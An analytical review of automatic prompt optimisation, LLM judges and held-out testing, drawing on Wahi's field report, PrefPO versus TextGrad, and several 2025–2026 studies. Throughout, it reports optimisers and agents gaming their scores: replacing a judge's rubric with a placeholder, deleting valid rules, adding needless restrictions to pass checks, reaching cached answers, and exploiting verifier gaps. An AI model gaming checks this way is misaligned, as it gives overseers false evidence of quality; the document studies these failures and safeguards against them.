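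The 80.0% is probably too high, but the 23.1% may have been too low. In one case, because an expected phrase was missing, the judge had failed a correct explanation of why a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. Some of the rise may therefore come from the judge passing correct explanations it would previously have failed. The sample was probably tiny. Each compliance suite has at most 19 cases, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, whereas 80.0% requires 5, 10 or 15 cases. If both figures come from one suite, the number of scored explanations changed between the two measurements.

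The code-quality loop tuned a judge's prompt so that its ratings, from 1 to 5, would match a set of reference ratings. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without the expected ratings, and the program that read its answers recorded a default of 3 for each missing rating. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit caught the error.

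A constant rating can beat a real judge because this measure can penalise consistent leniency more than a failure to distinguish between repositories. Suppose four repositories have reference ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5 puts them in the right order but has an average error of 1. A program that always returns 3 has an average error of 0.5 but doesn't distinguish between the repositories. Wahi's original judge gave too many 4s and 5s, so it was vulnerable in the same way.

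The simple repair is to count a malformed answer as wrong. Engineers at Dropbox did this when they tuned a judge that rates how relevant a document is to a search, as Wang and Meyerzon (2026) describe in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*. With a small model, Gemma-3-12B, the original prompt produced 358 malformed answers out of 856. Using a score that penalised such answers, MIPROv2 found a prompt that produced only nine.

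Defects in the test program can mislead people even when no optimiser is involved. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports that a newer model seemed better at a database task to an Anthropic engineer. The model tended to cap the number of rows in its queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test program. Once the engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. An optimiser would presumably have kept any prompt that encouraged this behaviour.

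Wrong labels did more damage in Wahi's loops than a wrong default. A program that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the comment, even if the comment described a violation. One agreement was labelled compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The model correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt to prevent the false alarm. A better judge would not have helped, since this one applied the label faithfully, and neither would held-out cases labelled by the same program.

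Fixed rules can also be wrong. To compare a model's quotation $A$ with the reviewer's quotation $B$, the compliance suites divided the number of words they share by the number of words in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \ge 0.5$$

Correct quotations often failed because the model left out boilerplate or replaced it with an ellipsis, as human reviewers do. If the reviewer marks 40 different words and the model quotes only the 15 that matter, the score is 0.375 and the quotation fails. If the model quotes all 40 along with 40 irrelevant ones, the score is 0.5 and the quotation passes. Wahi doesn't report an optimiser exploiting this threshold, but one that did would have learned to quote too much.

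Scores were most overstated in runs where agents could reach cached answers. On a suite of 47 contract cases, agents scored 100% in these runs, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment.

Optimisers do not always exploit errors like these. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes an optimiser for the software around a model. Its main gain came from a rule that corrected real control errors, and the gain carried over to types of task for which the optimiser had not tuned the rule. On a shopping benchmark with a reward that is easier to game, the optimiser made no change. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a program selected successive agents by a numerical grade, but the researchers kept that grade separate from the feedback that the agents used while working. Over the series, the share of 38 held-out cases in which the agent gamed its feedback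 fell from 55% to 32%. The researchers can't tell which changes caused the fall, so it is unclear whether the separation contributed. Wahi, who collected failures while doing other work, warns readers not to infer from the list how common each failure is.

### Moving the decision away from the judge

Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its rubric, without success, and concludes that the judge should advise while fixed rules decide. The proposed system splits the work among several components so that no single component can both propose a change and apply it.

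1. A coordinating agent, the only component that can run tests or edit files, runs the current prompt on the training cases and collects the failures.
2. A critic, which is a language model without tools, explains what caused the failures. It may not suggest new wording.
3. An optimiser, also without tools, drafts a small edit to the prompt.
4. Mechanical checks reject the edit if it adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the model to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. The limit rises to five instructions when the critic has called for a restructuring.
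5. An LLM auditor, which Wahi calls the Teacher, reads the edit and judges whether it is general, well structured, concise and possible to carry out.
6. The coordinating agent applies the edit, reruns the training cases and keeps the edit if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

The Teacher can veto an edit but can't approve one that has failed a mechanical check. After a rejection, the optimiser gets the reasons and may revise its draft up to three times. Wahi admits that this recreates the original problem on a smaller scale, because the optimiser learns what this Teacher will accept.

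Running the mechanical checks first also saves money, because they cost almost nothing. On the largest suite, running the test cases used about 45 million tokens, while the critic, the optimiser and the Teacher together used about 15,000.

The strictest limits apply to examples, because an optimiser can overfit by copying a test case into the prompt. Wahi requires each new example to replace names and dates with placeholders, reconstruct the pattern of a case without quoting it, and state the principle it illustrates. The Teacher also looks for stretches of about ten words that match a training case, although ordinary string matching could do that more reliably.

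Dropbox had the same problem. Its optimiser copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the training examples into the prompt, which raised the training score but did not help with new cases. Some of its prompts also changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon responded by adding prohibitions to the feedback that the optimiser receives. The optimiser is a language model and may not obey them, and Wang and Meyerzon do not report how often it ignored them. A mechanical check that the prompt still asks for ratings from 1 to 5 would be easy to write.

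Wang (2026) reports in *Optimizing GEPA for production* that at Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 500 made the prompts 75% longer and lowered performance by 2%. Limiting prompts to 1,500 characters cut them to about a quarter of their unrestricted length and lowered performance by 0.8%. Wang recommends the limit as protection against overfitting. But the company measured performance on a fixed held-out set, where less overfitting should have raised the result, so the figures show only that much shorter prompts performed almost as well.

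Wahi's last safeguard is to plant a case that no honest answer can pass and treat a perfect score as a warning. The idea came from an authoring mistake in the suite of 47 contract cases, where one case required the model to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract produces that answer, so agents that scored 100% must have had access to the answers. This safeguard would not have caught the preamble of favourite terms, because that prompt passed cases without access to the answers.

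### What the safeguards caught

In about fifty iterations across the ten suites, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder had replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The total overstates what the new safeguards achieved. The six reversals came from rerunning the cases and comparing pass rates, which ordinary optimisers also do. They are better evidence against the Teacher than for the safeguards, because the Teacher had approved all six edits, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The two rejections for too many examples occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples while the check allowed one. The placeholder is the deleted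 rubric from the early prototype, which automatic selection promoted and a person caught. That leaves three edits that told the model to use tools it should not have used and one alarm from the impossible case.

Even the reversals may have added little, because Wahi's optimiser drafts only one edit at a time. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) used a set of logic puzzles to test whether it helps to check rewrites before adopting them. Results were significantly better than with unchecked rewrites when the optimiser wrote five variants at each step and kept the best, but not when it wrote and checked only one. With only 15 runs of each version, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but the result suggests that the extra attempts helped more than being able to reject a bad one.

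The field report cannot show that the safeguards led to better prompts, because no comparable loop ran without them. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimiser to a companion paper. Wahi, the sole author, also ran most tests only once, used models from one family and cannot release the systems. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases. For the code-quality suite, engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. Wahi points out that this gives a language model the position of authority that the paper warns against. These limits leave open how often the failures happen and how much the safeguards help, but they cast little doubt on the individual failures, since one occurrence is enough to show that a failure is possible.

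### Testing a change on cases the optimiser has not seen

The report's best evidence of real improvement comes from its largest suite, 100 contracts for a model to edit. Wahi set aside 19 cases at the start and let the optimiser work on the other 81. The critic, the optimiser and the Teacher never saw the 19 held-out cases, and the coordinating agent saw only the overall pass rate on them. After tuning, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and by 10.5 points on the held-out ones.

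Wahi considers it unlikely that the two figures match by coincidence, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. One case fewer would have given 5.3 points and one more 15.8. Rerunning an unchanged suite could shift the result by a case, so the match is weaker evidence than the decimals suggest. An LLM judge also scored both groups, so a prompt that exploited the judge's bias towards certain words would have raised both scores equally. The safeguards don't explain the result either, because none of them rejected anything during this run.

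Held-out cases do show how much of a score is due to luck, if there are enough of them. The self-rewriting loops in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* used exact scoring rules, so no judge could distort the results. In runs whose design the researchers had fixed in advance, the final score on 16 selection items was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Established optimisers had the same problem. On the question-sorting task, GEPA's score on 16 validation items rose by 38.8 points, while held-out accuracy rose by 19.2. On bank customers' queries, the validation score rose by 18.8 points and held-out accuracy by 1.2. Exact scoring rules therefore do not prevent overstated scores when the sample is small.

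In the same experiments, none of the stricter rules for accepting changes reliably improved the final prompt, so tightening Wahi's loop, which accepts ties, would not necessarily help. Requiring a statistically significant win rejected good changes along with bad ones, which lost 7.4 points of real improvement with one model and 12.3 with another on the same task. A separate audit, which scored the first and current prompts on 64 items not used in selection, removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The audit used a tenth of the resources that the search did, but an error of 5.7 points is still about as large as many of the gains. Most of Wahi's held-out sets were much smaller, with four to eight cases, so a single case was worth between 12 and 25 points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases had no held-out set.

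The sample matters just as much when the scorer is an LLM judge. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to tune an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Wrong answers received no reward. For other answers, the reward depended mainly on whether the links worked and whether LLM judges found that the sources were relevant and supported the claims. The researchers used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, and the three sets shared no topics. The reward rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks but by 0.079 on the test tasks. It rose by 0.290 in validation and 0.130 in testing in a second run, and by 0.147 and 0.112 in a third.

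Nearly half of the winning prompt in the first run consisted of training questions with their answers. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the inflated validation score came from choosing among prompts with a small sample and a noisy judge, as the formula for the winner's error predicts, rather than from these copied examples. The validation tasks covered other topics, and even on the 24 training questions themselves, the prompt raised the reward by only 0.090, hardly more than on unfamiliar topics. When the team removed the copied examples by hand and kept the general rules, the shorter prompt retained 57% of the gain on 100 test tasks, and the remaining difference was within the range of chance. Copied examples may therefore be a less dangerous form of overfitting than Wahi's strict limits imply, at least for an agent that can look up the facts anyway.

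The researchers also checked whether the gain depended on the original judges, which were all OpenAI models. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judged the citations on 12 test tasks instead, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. Twelve tasks are few, but adding more held-out cases with the same judges would not test whether the gain depended on them.

Held-out cases are useful only if the optimiser never sees them. In a diagnostic experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an optimiser that received the test examples as feedback reached 95.3% accuracy on them, compared with 73.4% when it did not. Hidden cases are also less informative if they resemble the training cases too closely. *TextReg* (2026) points out that a tuned prompt can perform well on new cases from the same source and still get worse on harder or slightly different tasks, often after accumulating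 narrow instructions. Testing the bridge summariser on 200 unseen articles from the same local newspaper would not show how well it summarises court reports.

### Rules for form, judgement for meaning

Mechanical checks detect faults of form much better than faults of meaning. The false bridge summary would pass a check for a single sentence of fewer than 25 words. Requiring the word "approved" would exclude it, but would also exclude the true version with "backed". The prompt with the preamble of favourite terms would probably have passed as well, since it broke no rule about format or tools and its score went up, and only the Teacher would have had grounds to reject it.

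Wahi accepts that rules catch only what someone thought to write down, and keeps the Teacher for questions of meaning. For example, an optimiser might add an instruction to reject contract terms above a certain length. The limit might come from a published standard, or the optimiser might have inferred it from three failing test cases that happened to exceed it. The wording can be identical in both cases, so no program can tell from the text whether the rule will hold for new contracts. Wahi replies that the surrounding rules limit the damage a mistaken Teacher can do, but they do so only in the areas they cover. If the Teacher approves a misleading instruction that breaks no rule, the remaining test is the pass rate, which in the free-form contract suites comes from another LLM judge. Wahi lists three of the report's eleven types of failure as having no mechanical answer. One is a judge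 misjudging how serious a problem is. In the report's example, a judge failed a model for not flagging a stray semicolon, even though the model had flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal.

Fixed checks that try to assess substance can reject good work. Scale AI examined a benchmark of office tasks. One task requires an agent to read emails, pick out the real approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader compares the result once with a reference file and gives a score of 0 or 1. A leading model got 0 and two weaker ones got 1. Anthropic also warns that capable models can find solutions that the designers of a fixed test did not anticipate.

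Fixed checks can also be gamed. For *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote code to verify the answers of AlphaEvolve, a program that searches for high-scoring constructions. The search was very good at finding weaknesses in that code, such as its acceptance of degenerate shapes or too generous a tolerance for approximate solutions. Wahi rightly describes the controlling checks as impossible to persuade, but a search can still find what they fail to cover.

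*Autonomous Agent Learning in Production* (2026) says that most areas of application have no mechanical test of success. In its optimiser, an LLM judge therefore scores candidate versions on recent user requests, and a person decides which version goes live. However, the experiments used coding benchmarks with fixed tests, so they do not show how well this arrangement works when the judge is the only scorer.

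Dropbox brought people in earlier for its most important judge, on which several other systems depended. Staff looked at cases where the judge disagreed with human raters and wrote down what the judge had got wrong. Engineers condensed these notes into one-line rules, such as one saying that documents more than a year old should usually get a lower rating. The optimiser could only choose which rules to include and how to combine them. Wang and Meyerzon report a substantial improvement from a series of such small changes. The optimiser could still pick an unhelpful rule if the score was flawed, but it could no longer fill the prompt with keywords or delete the rubric.

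## Third view: the way prompts are rewritten causes the damage

On the third view, much of the damage happens when a model receives a critique and writes whatever instructions seem to answer it. Most optimisers work this way, though Dropbox's engineers let theirs choose rules but not write them. If this view is right, a developer could reduce the damage by changing how the program edits prompts, while keeping the same criteria and scorer.

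In the bridge example, the rewriting model responded to a complaint about missing details by adding, among other things, an instruction to keep the article's own phrases. It could instead have written "state what the council decided and how it reached the decision", which would have restored the details without encouraging the summariser to copy. The scores do not determine which instruction the model writes first.

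### The same criteria with different editing

Singhal and colleagues compared prompt-editing methods on IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum length or a banned letter. GPT-4o handled most of the 541 prompts, so they kept the 148 on which it failed at least once in 20 attempts. It passed 39.9% of these on a single attempt. Each method then tuned every prompt separately for 15 rounds. GPT-5 wrote the critiques and the new prompts, and GPT-4o responded to the prompts.

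TextGrad repeatedly revises a single prompt, while PrefPO compares two prompts at a time and revises the loser. PrefPO tells the rewriting model to keep the core task exactly the same. The PrefPO-Minimal variant also asks for minimal changes and no ad hoc additions.

GPT-4.1 then judged whether the new prompts restricted the output more than the criteria required, in ways that made the checks easier to pass. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking. For example, TextGrad changed a request for "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". The 15 extra sentences protect against a miscount, but the exact count rules out a 55-sentence answer that the user would have accepted. In other cases, TextGrad banned words that the original prompt never mentioned. The judge's instructions include a prompt for a dog-cage advertisement that had to stay under 200 words and use "unfortunately" three to five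 times. A rewritten version demanded at most 150 words and exactly three uses.

| | Original prompts | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO-Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for hacking | 12.8% | 86% | 37% | 31% |
| Passed all 20 attempts | – | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| Average pass rate | 39.9% (one attempt) | 92.7% | 91.5% | 88.7% |
| Length relative to the original | 1 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Rise in share of repeated three-word sequences | – | 11.7 points | 4.4 points | 1.2 points |
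| Judge's rating of prompt quality, out of 6 | 5.50 | 2.76 | 5.16 | 5.26 |

Most of the hacks seem not to have helped prompts pass. When the results are converted to counts, the judge flagged about 72 more prompts from TextGrad than from PrefPO, but TextGrad had only about three more prompts that passed every attempt, a difference well within the margin of error.

One case shows how restrictive a rewritten prompt can become. The task was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with a fixed sentence. TextGrad's 4,002-character prompt banned quotation marks, apostrophes, contractions and accented letters from the whole poem, and told the model to check the numerical code of the last character. PrefPO's prompt had 350 characters and the minimal version 302. All three prompts passed on every attempt, so TextGrad's bans restricted the poem without producing a higher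 score than the shorter prompts.

### What the judge counted as a hack

The percentages are a poor measure of how serious the hacks were. The judge considered only restrictions on structure and format, so it would count a prompt that told the model not to repeat its closing sentence elsewhere, to which few users would object, but not one that changed the subject of the poem. It also flagged one of the original, unrewritten prompts, a request for startup ideas, because it asked for an answer in English, which the criteria did not mention. Singhal and colleagues therefore advise readers to compare the rates with each other and not take any of them at face value.

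No person checked the hacking labels. The judge labelled each prompt three times, and the three labels matched in 83% to 91% of cases, but it could have made the same mistake each time. Singhal and colleagues were also testing their own method, PrefPO. They asked 16 colleagues at their company, Distyl AI, to rate 10 prompts from each method for readability, specification and ease of maintenance, without telling them which method had produced each prompt. PrefPO averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad 2.60. The raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

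Length may explain much of the difference in hacking rates. The judge goes through a prompt line by line, and a single unnecessary restriction is enough to flag it, so a longer prompt has more chances to fail. Suppose that every stretch of text as long as the original has the same 12.8% chance of containing a hack. A prompt that has grown by a factor of $g$ then gets flagged with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.128)^g$$

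For growth of 2.2, 4.7 and 14.7 times, this gives 26%, 47% and 87%, compared with the judge's actual rates of 31%, 37% and 86%. The calculation is crude, because hacks are not spread evenly through a prompt and the growth figures are averages over every prompt in the search, whereas the formula should apply to each prompt separately. Still, it suggests that PrefPO hacks less mainly because it adds less text to prompts. This is still a difference in editing, as the third view requires, but it makes the use of paired comparisons less important.

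### The price of minimal edits

PrefPO and its minimal variant differ only in one clause of the rewriting instruction, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the third view. The clause halved the growth of the prompts. With it, the judge flagged hacks in about nine fewer of the 148 prompts, but about ten fewer prompts passed all 20 attempts. Part of PrefPO's score may therefore have come from the hacks. Singhal and colleagues do not report whether the prompts that stopped passing were the ones that lost their extra restrictions.

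The lower score may have other causes. A rewriting model that has to make minimal changes may leave out useful clarifications along with the hacks. It may also need more rounds, since the variant reached 65% after five rounds and 72% after ten, compared with 78% and 82% for PrefPO. Chance could also account for some of the gap, because each final figure has a margin of error of six or seven points.

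The pass measure also rewarded safety margins. A prompt that works 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing 20 attempts in a row, so asking for 65 sentences improves the score if it eliminates the occasional miscount. The minimal variant's average pass rate was nearly 50 points above that of the original prompts and only four points below TextGrad's. A developer who could tolerate an occasional failure would therefore lose little by asking for minimal edits. This gives the second view some support, because the strictness of the score determined how much a hack could raise it.

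Singhal and colleagues found that the choice of rewriting model affected results more than the choice of judge. When GPT-4o filled both roles, replacing the rewriter with GPT-5 raised the share of prompts that passed every attempt by 11.5%, while replacing the judge raised it by 6.1%. They did not measure hacking in this comparison, so we can't tell whether the stronger rewriter's gain came from better instructions or more effective hacking.

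### Why prompts grow

Singhal and colleagues suggest two reasons why their method adds less text. A judge can pick the better of two outputs more reliably than it can score each one, which may lead to more cautious edits. Changes also have less chance to accumulate, because the program edits only the losing prompt and returns the result to a pool.

The second effect could be large. TextGrad's fifteenth version comes from 15 successive edits. PrefPO starts from two prompts, and if the loser were always a random member of the pool, the fifteenth rewrite would on average be only about three edits away from a starting prompt. A fair test of paired comparison would give both methods equally long chains of edits, and the paper does not include one. Stopping TextGrad early would have lowered its pass rate, since after five rounds only 76% of its prompts passed every attempt.

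Long prompts brought no visible advantage on reasoning problems. Singhal and colleagues also ran four optimisers on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier models did poorly. TextGrad's prompts reached about 10,000 characters on some tasks, but its average accuracy was the lowest of the four at 0.850, compared with 0.870 for GEPA, 0.873 for MIPROv2 and 0.875 for PrefPO. Up to 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, probably because they contain worked examples in a fixed layout, but this did not noticeably hurt accuracy. Repetition makes a prompt harder for people to maintain but is a poor indicator of whether it works.

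*TextReg* treats growth as harmful mainly when the added rules are narrow. In a task of counting objects, "list each item before giving the total" helps with every question, while "count tomatoes as vegetables" helps with very few. The paper combines length and narrowness into one measure of a prompt's inefficiency:

$$I(p) = |p| \times \bigl(1 - \bar{s}(p)\bigr)$$

Here $|p|$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average relevance, on a scale from 0 to 1, of its rules to the inputs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with an average relevance of 0.2 scores 800, and a prompt of 200 tokens with an average relevance of 0.9 scores 20.

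A program can count tokens but can't measure relevance directly, so the optimiser in *TextReg* relies on a model's judgement. Before each rewrite, the model sorts the critiques into general rules, patches for particular cases and remarks about style, and keeps only the general rules. The optimiser also keeps a record of which corrections recur, and treats recurrence as evidence that a correction is general. After the rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has become much longer, and the model judges whether it has become narrower. If so, the rewriter is next told to compress or generalise the prompt, although corrections that the task needs take priority.

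This optimiser's accuracy was up to 11.8% higher than TextGrad's on reasoning tests that differed from the training cases. That is the best result among several comparisons, but it supports the idea that better editing can help when the task and the examples stay the same. It is less clear whether better editing reduces gaming, because a broad rule can exploit a score as easily as a narrow one. For example, the rule "Keep the article's own phrases" applies to every article, so the filter could let it through.

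Shortening prompts can also be risky. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a "brevity bias", in which optimisation drifts towards short, generic prompts that lack the detail needed for work such as programming or using tools. In a case study with AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, a model had to rewrite all its accumulated advice at every step. A rewrite could suddenly reduce the advice to a much shorter summary, and performance then dropped sharply.

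Research on agents' stored notes suggests that the way text is shortened matters. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that could delete old notes did better than agents that could only add new ones, while repeatedly rewriting notes in place gradually degraded them. Although this evidence concerns notes rather than prompts, a prompt optimiser could likewise add and delete separate rules while keeping the others word for word. Wahi's limit on the number of instructions an edit may change similarly restricts rewriting.

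### Several criteria in one prompt

Rewriting a prompt is harder when the model must address criticisms of several qualities at once. Darshan and Divekar (2026) studied this in *When Gradients Collide*, using a judge that rates summaries from 1 to 5 on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the source. The judge's starting instruction for each criterion was "Rate from 1 to 5." They measured success by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the judge ranks summaries exactly as human experts do and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

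In their version of TextGrad, a second model critiques the judge's ratings by comparing them with the experts', condenses the critiques into suggested edits (the textual gradient), and rewrites the instructions for the criteria, leaving the rest of the prompt fixed. Each stage can handle the criteria separately or together. Darshan and Divekar tested four arrangements that produce a single prompt for all criteria, and a fifth that tunes a separate prompt for each. With judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, they ran every arrangement twice, once rejecting rewrites that increased the average error on validation cases and once accepting every rewrite. They later used the stronger DeepSeek v4 models to repeat the runs with rejection. The table lists the gain in average correlation from the starting prompt to the best of 12 steps.

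| Final prompts | Steps that combine the criteria | Qwen3, worse rewrites rejected | Qwen3, all accepted | DeepSeek v4, worse rewrites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.117 |
| One | None | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |
| One | Rewriting | 0 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| One | Suggestions and rewriting | 0 | 0 | 0.039 |
| One | Critiques, suggestions and rewriting | 0.012 | 0 | 0.026 |

In 6 of the 10 Qwen3 configurations, no rewrite beat "Rate from 1 to 5." Some rewrites were much worse. When the program accepted every rewrite and combined the criteria only in the rewriting step, the correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step. Rejecting bad rewrites prevented such losses but did not produce good rewrites. The gains are overestimated because the best step was chosen after the results were known, so a gain could never be negative. With only three runs of each arrangement,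 the smallest gains may be due to chance.

Darshan and Divekar blame what they call gradient dilution. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how closely each set of suggestions focused on a given criterion, from 1 to 10. Suggestions written for one criterion at a time averaged 9.0, while those covering all four together averaged 3.7. The rewriting model followed the suggestions closely in every arrangement, so they attribute the problem to the feedback rather than to the model's compliance with it.

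The measurement method explains part of the fall from 9.0 to 3.7. Advice about other criteria lowered the rating for each criterion, so a text with excellent advice on all four would still score poorly on each. The suggestions also had to fit into three paragraphs, whether they covered one criterion or four.

More focused feedback did not reliably lead to better prompts either. With Qwen3, the largest gain for a single prompt came from the arrangement that combined the criteria at every step. With DeepSeek v4, the focus rating again fell by about half, from 8.78 to 4.25, when one model wrote suggestions for all four criteria, but the gain was 0.039 with and without the combined suggestions. The separate prompts gained most with DeepSeek v4 because they started much lower, at 0.287 versus about 0.38. They finished at 0.403, below all four single-prompt arrangements, which reached 0.409 to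 0.429. Combining the criteria does seem to dilute the feedback, but these results don't show that dilution is what keeps the prompts from improving more.

In a second experiment, Darshan and Divekar found a problem that better feedback would not solve. For each criterion, they took the instruction that had worked best with Qwen3 when tuned alone, then combined the four instructions in one prompt. The combined prompt had an average correlation of 0.220, lower than both the separately tuned prompts (0.305) and the untuned single prompt (0.284). Choosing the instructions by two other measures of accuracy gave 0.231 and 0.232, also below the untuned prompt.

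They attribute this interference mainly to unequal length. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four, and they argue that the model pays too much attention to the longest text. Combining the instructions did hurt the judge, but length alone does not account for the breakdown by criterion on the web page for *When Gradients Collide* (2026). Consistency fell from 0.363 to 0.105 and coherence from 0.338 to 0.215, but relevance, which had by far the shortest instruction, rose from 0.168 to 0.257.

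Diluted feedback could plausibly affect prompts that generate text, because the optimiser writes its suggestions in the same way. Complaints about ROUGE-L, coverage and brevity might shrink to "be complete but concise", which gives the summariser little guidance. Interference could occur there too. The obvious remedy for a judge is to rate four criteria in four separate calls, at a higher cost, but this would not work for a summary, which has to satisfy all its criteria at once. Darshan and Divekar tested neither effect on generation prompts.

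Combined feedback may not always fail. On IFEval, PrefPO's judge considered all of a prompt's requirements together, and the pass rate still rose steeply. But requirements such as a word limit are easy to state in one line, unlike coherence. Pareto methods don't address either problem by themselves, because they choose among finished prompts without changing the feedback or the wording.

### Improvements that hurt without an optimiser

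An edit can do harm even when nobody is optimising a score. Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, took task-specific prompts and added general advice of the kind prompting guides recommend, such as giving only what the user requests, citing sources in brackets and refusing disallowed requests. The original test had 50 cases: 20 on extracting data into JSON, a structured format, 15 on answering questions from supplied sources, and 15 on following instructions. It used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, running on a desktop computer.

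With the added advice, Llama 3's pass rate fell from 100% to 90% on extraction and from 93.3% to 80% on source-based answers, but rose from 53.3% to 66.7% on following instructions. Each change amounts to two cases. Qwen lost one case on source-based answers, gained one on instructions and stayed at 100% on extraction. In the failed extractions, Llama 3 had wrapped the data in formatting marks. In the failed answers, it had added claims that the sources did not support.

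Commey tried to isolate the cause by adding parts of the advice separately. A short system message about following instructions changed nothing. The general rules alone reproduced Llama 3's loss on extraction, which fits Commey's explanation that the rules conflicted with the task's instructions. But on source-based answers, the loss appeared only with the full version of the advice. Commey ran every case five times, but the outputs were identical, so the repetitions add no evidence about other cases.

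An expanded version of the study used 30 cases per task and a stricter check that rejected JSON with any surrounding text. It also tried guidance that explicitly told the models to preserve each task's format and source rules. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed.

| Task | Model | Task prompt alone | General rules added | Full general prompt added | Rule-preserving guidance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
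| Extraction | Llama 3 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction | Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Source-based answers | Llama 3 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Source-based answers | Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Following instructions | Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Following instructions | Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

On extraction, the result reversed. With the task prompt alone, Llama 3 had passed all 20 original cases, but it passed none of the expanded set, which includes those 20. The most likely reason is the stricter check, since the earlier one could pick valid data out of the surrounding text. Whether the general advice counted as damage or as a large improvement therefore depended on the checker, which fits the second view better than the third.

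The source-based answers are better evidence that editing itself can do harm. The full general prompt and the guidance written to avoid conflicts with the task each lowered both models' scores. These checks looked only for citation marks and expected terms, so they can't show whether the answers became less faithful to the sources. Under the general rules, Llama 3 gained three cases and Qwen lost 17. Telling the rewriter to preserve the task, as PrefPO does, can't rule out such losses, because wording that is harmless with one model may lower another's score.

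## Does telling a model how it will be scored improve its work?

Commey's general rules changed the models' output without mentioning any score. A developer can also tell the model directly how its output will be graded, either by pasting the rubric into the prompt or by asking for high marks on a list of metrics. This can raise the score a great deal. It seems to improve the work mainly when the criteria include information about the task that the request left out, and to harm it when the easiest way to get a high score differs from what the user wants.

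### Criteria as information about the task

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, measured how much including a rubric in the prompt raises the score on that rubric. They gave four Qwen models medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric of weighted criteria. The models scored between 27% and 52% with the question alone and between 62% and 92% with the rubric added, a gain of 31 to 46 points.

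Rubrics like these give away much of the answer. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) includes part of one for a question about a sore ear. It gives credit for causes such as infection, earwax and swimmer's ear, and penalises recommending the patient's ear drops without first asking about them. A model given this rubric has been told what to include, and the same rubric is then used to mark its answer, so the gain isn't evidence that the answers improved in any way the rubric leaves out.

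Rezaei and colleagues' main experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the gain is general. They trained each model to choose the words it would have chosen if shown the rubric, then tested it on new questions without rubrics. Scores rose by 2 to 12 points. Some of the improvement evidently carried over, but most of the original gain probably came from seeing the criteria for the particular question. Incomplete training could also explain part of the difference between the two gains.

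A fairer test uses one rubric to guide the answer and another to grade it. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *EvoRubrics* while training a model to write rubrics. A second model revises its answer using the new rubric, and they measure the improvement with a rubric prepared in advance. For tasks without prepared rubrics, they use the new rubric both to guide the revision and to grade it, so a pointless criterion such as "mention the weather" could earn credit simply because the revision followed it.

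Scoring criteria also leave a model more freedom than a reference answer does. Bablani and colleagues measured how likely a small Qwen model was to produce various good answers to health questions. When the prompt included a reference answer, each token of that answer was on average about three times as probable as a token of the other good answers. When the prompt included a rubric instead, a token of the reference answer was about half as probable as a token of the others. This matters for ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by its resemblance to one reference even when many different summaries would be acceptable.

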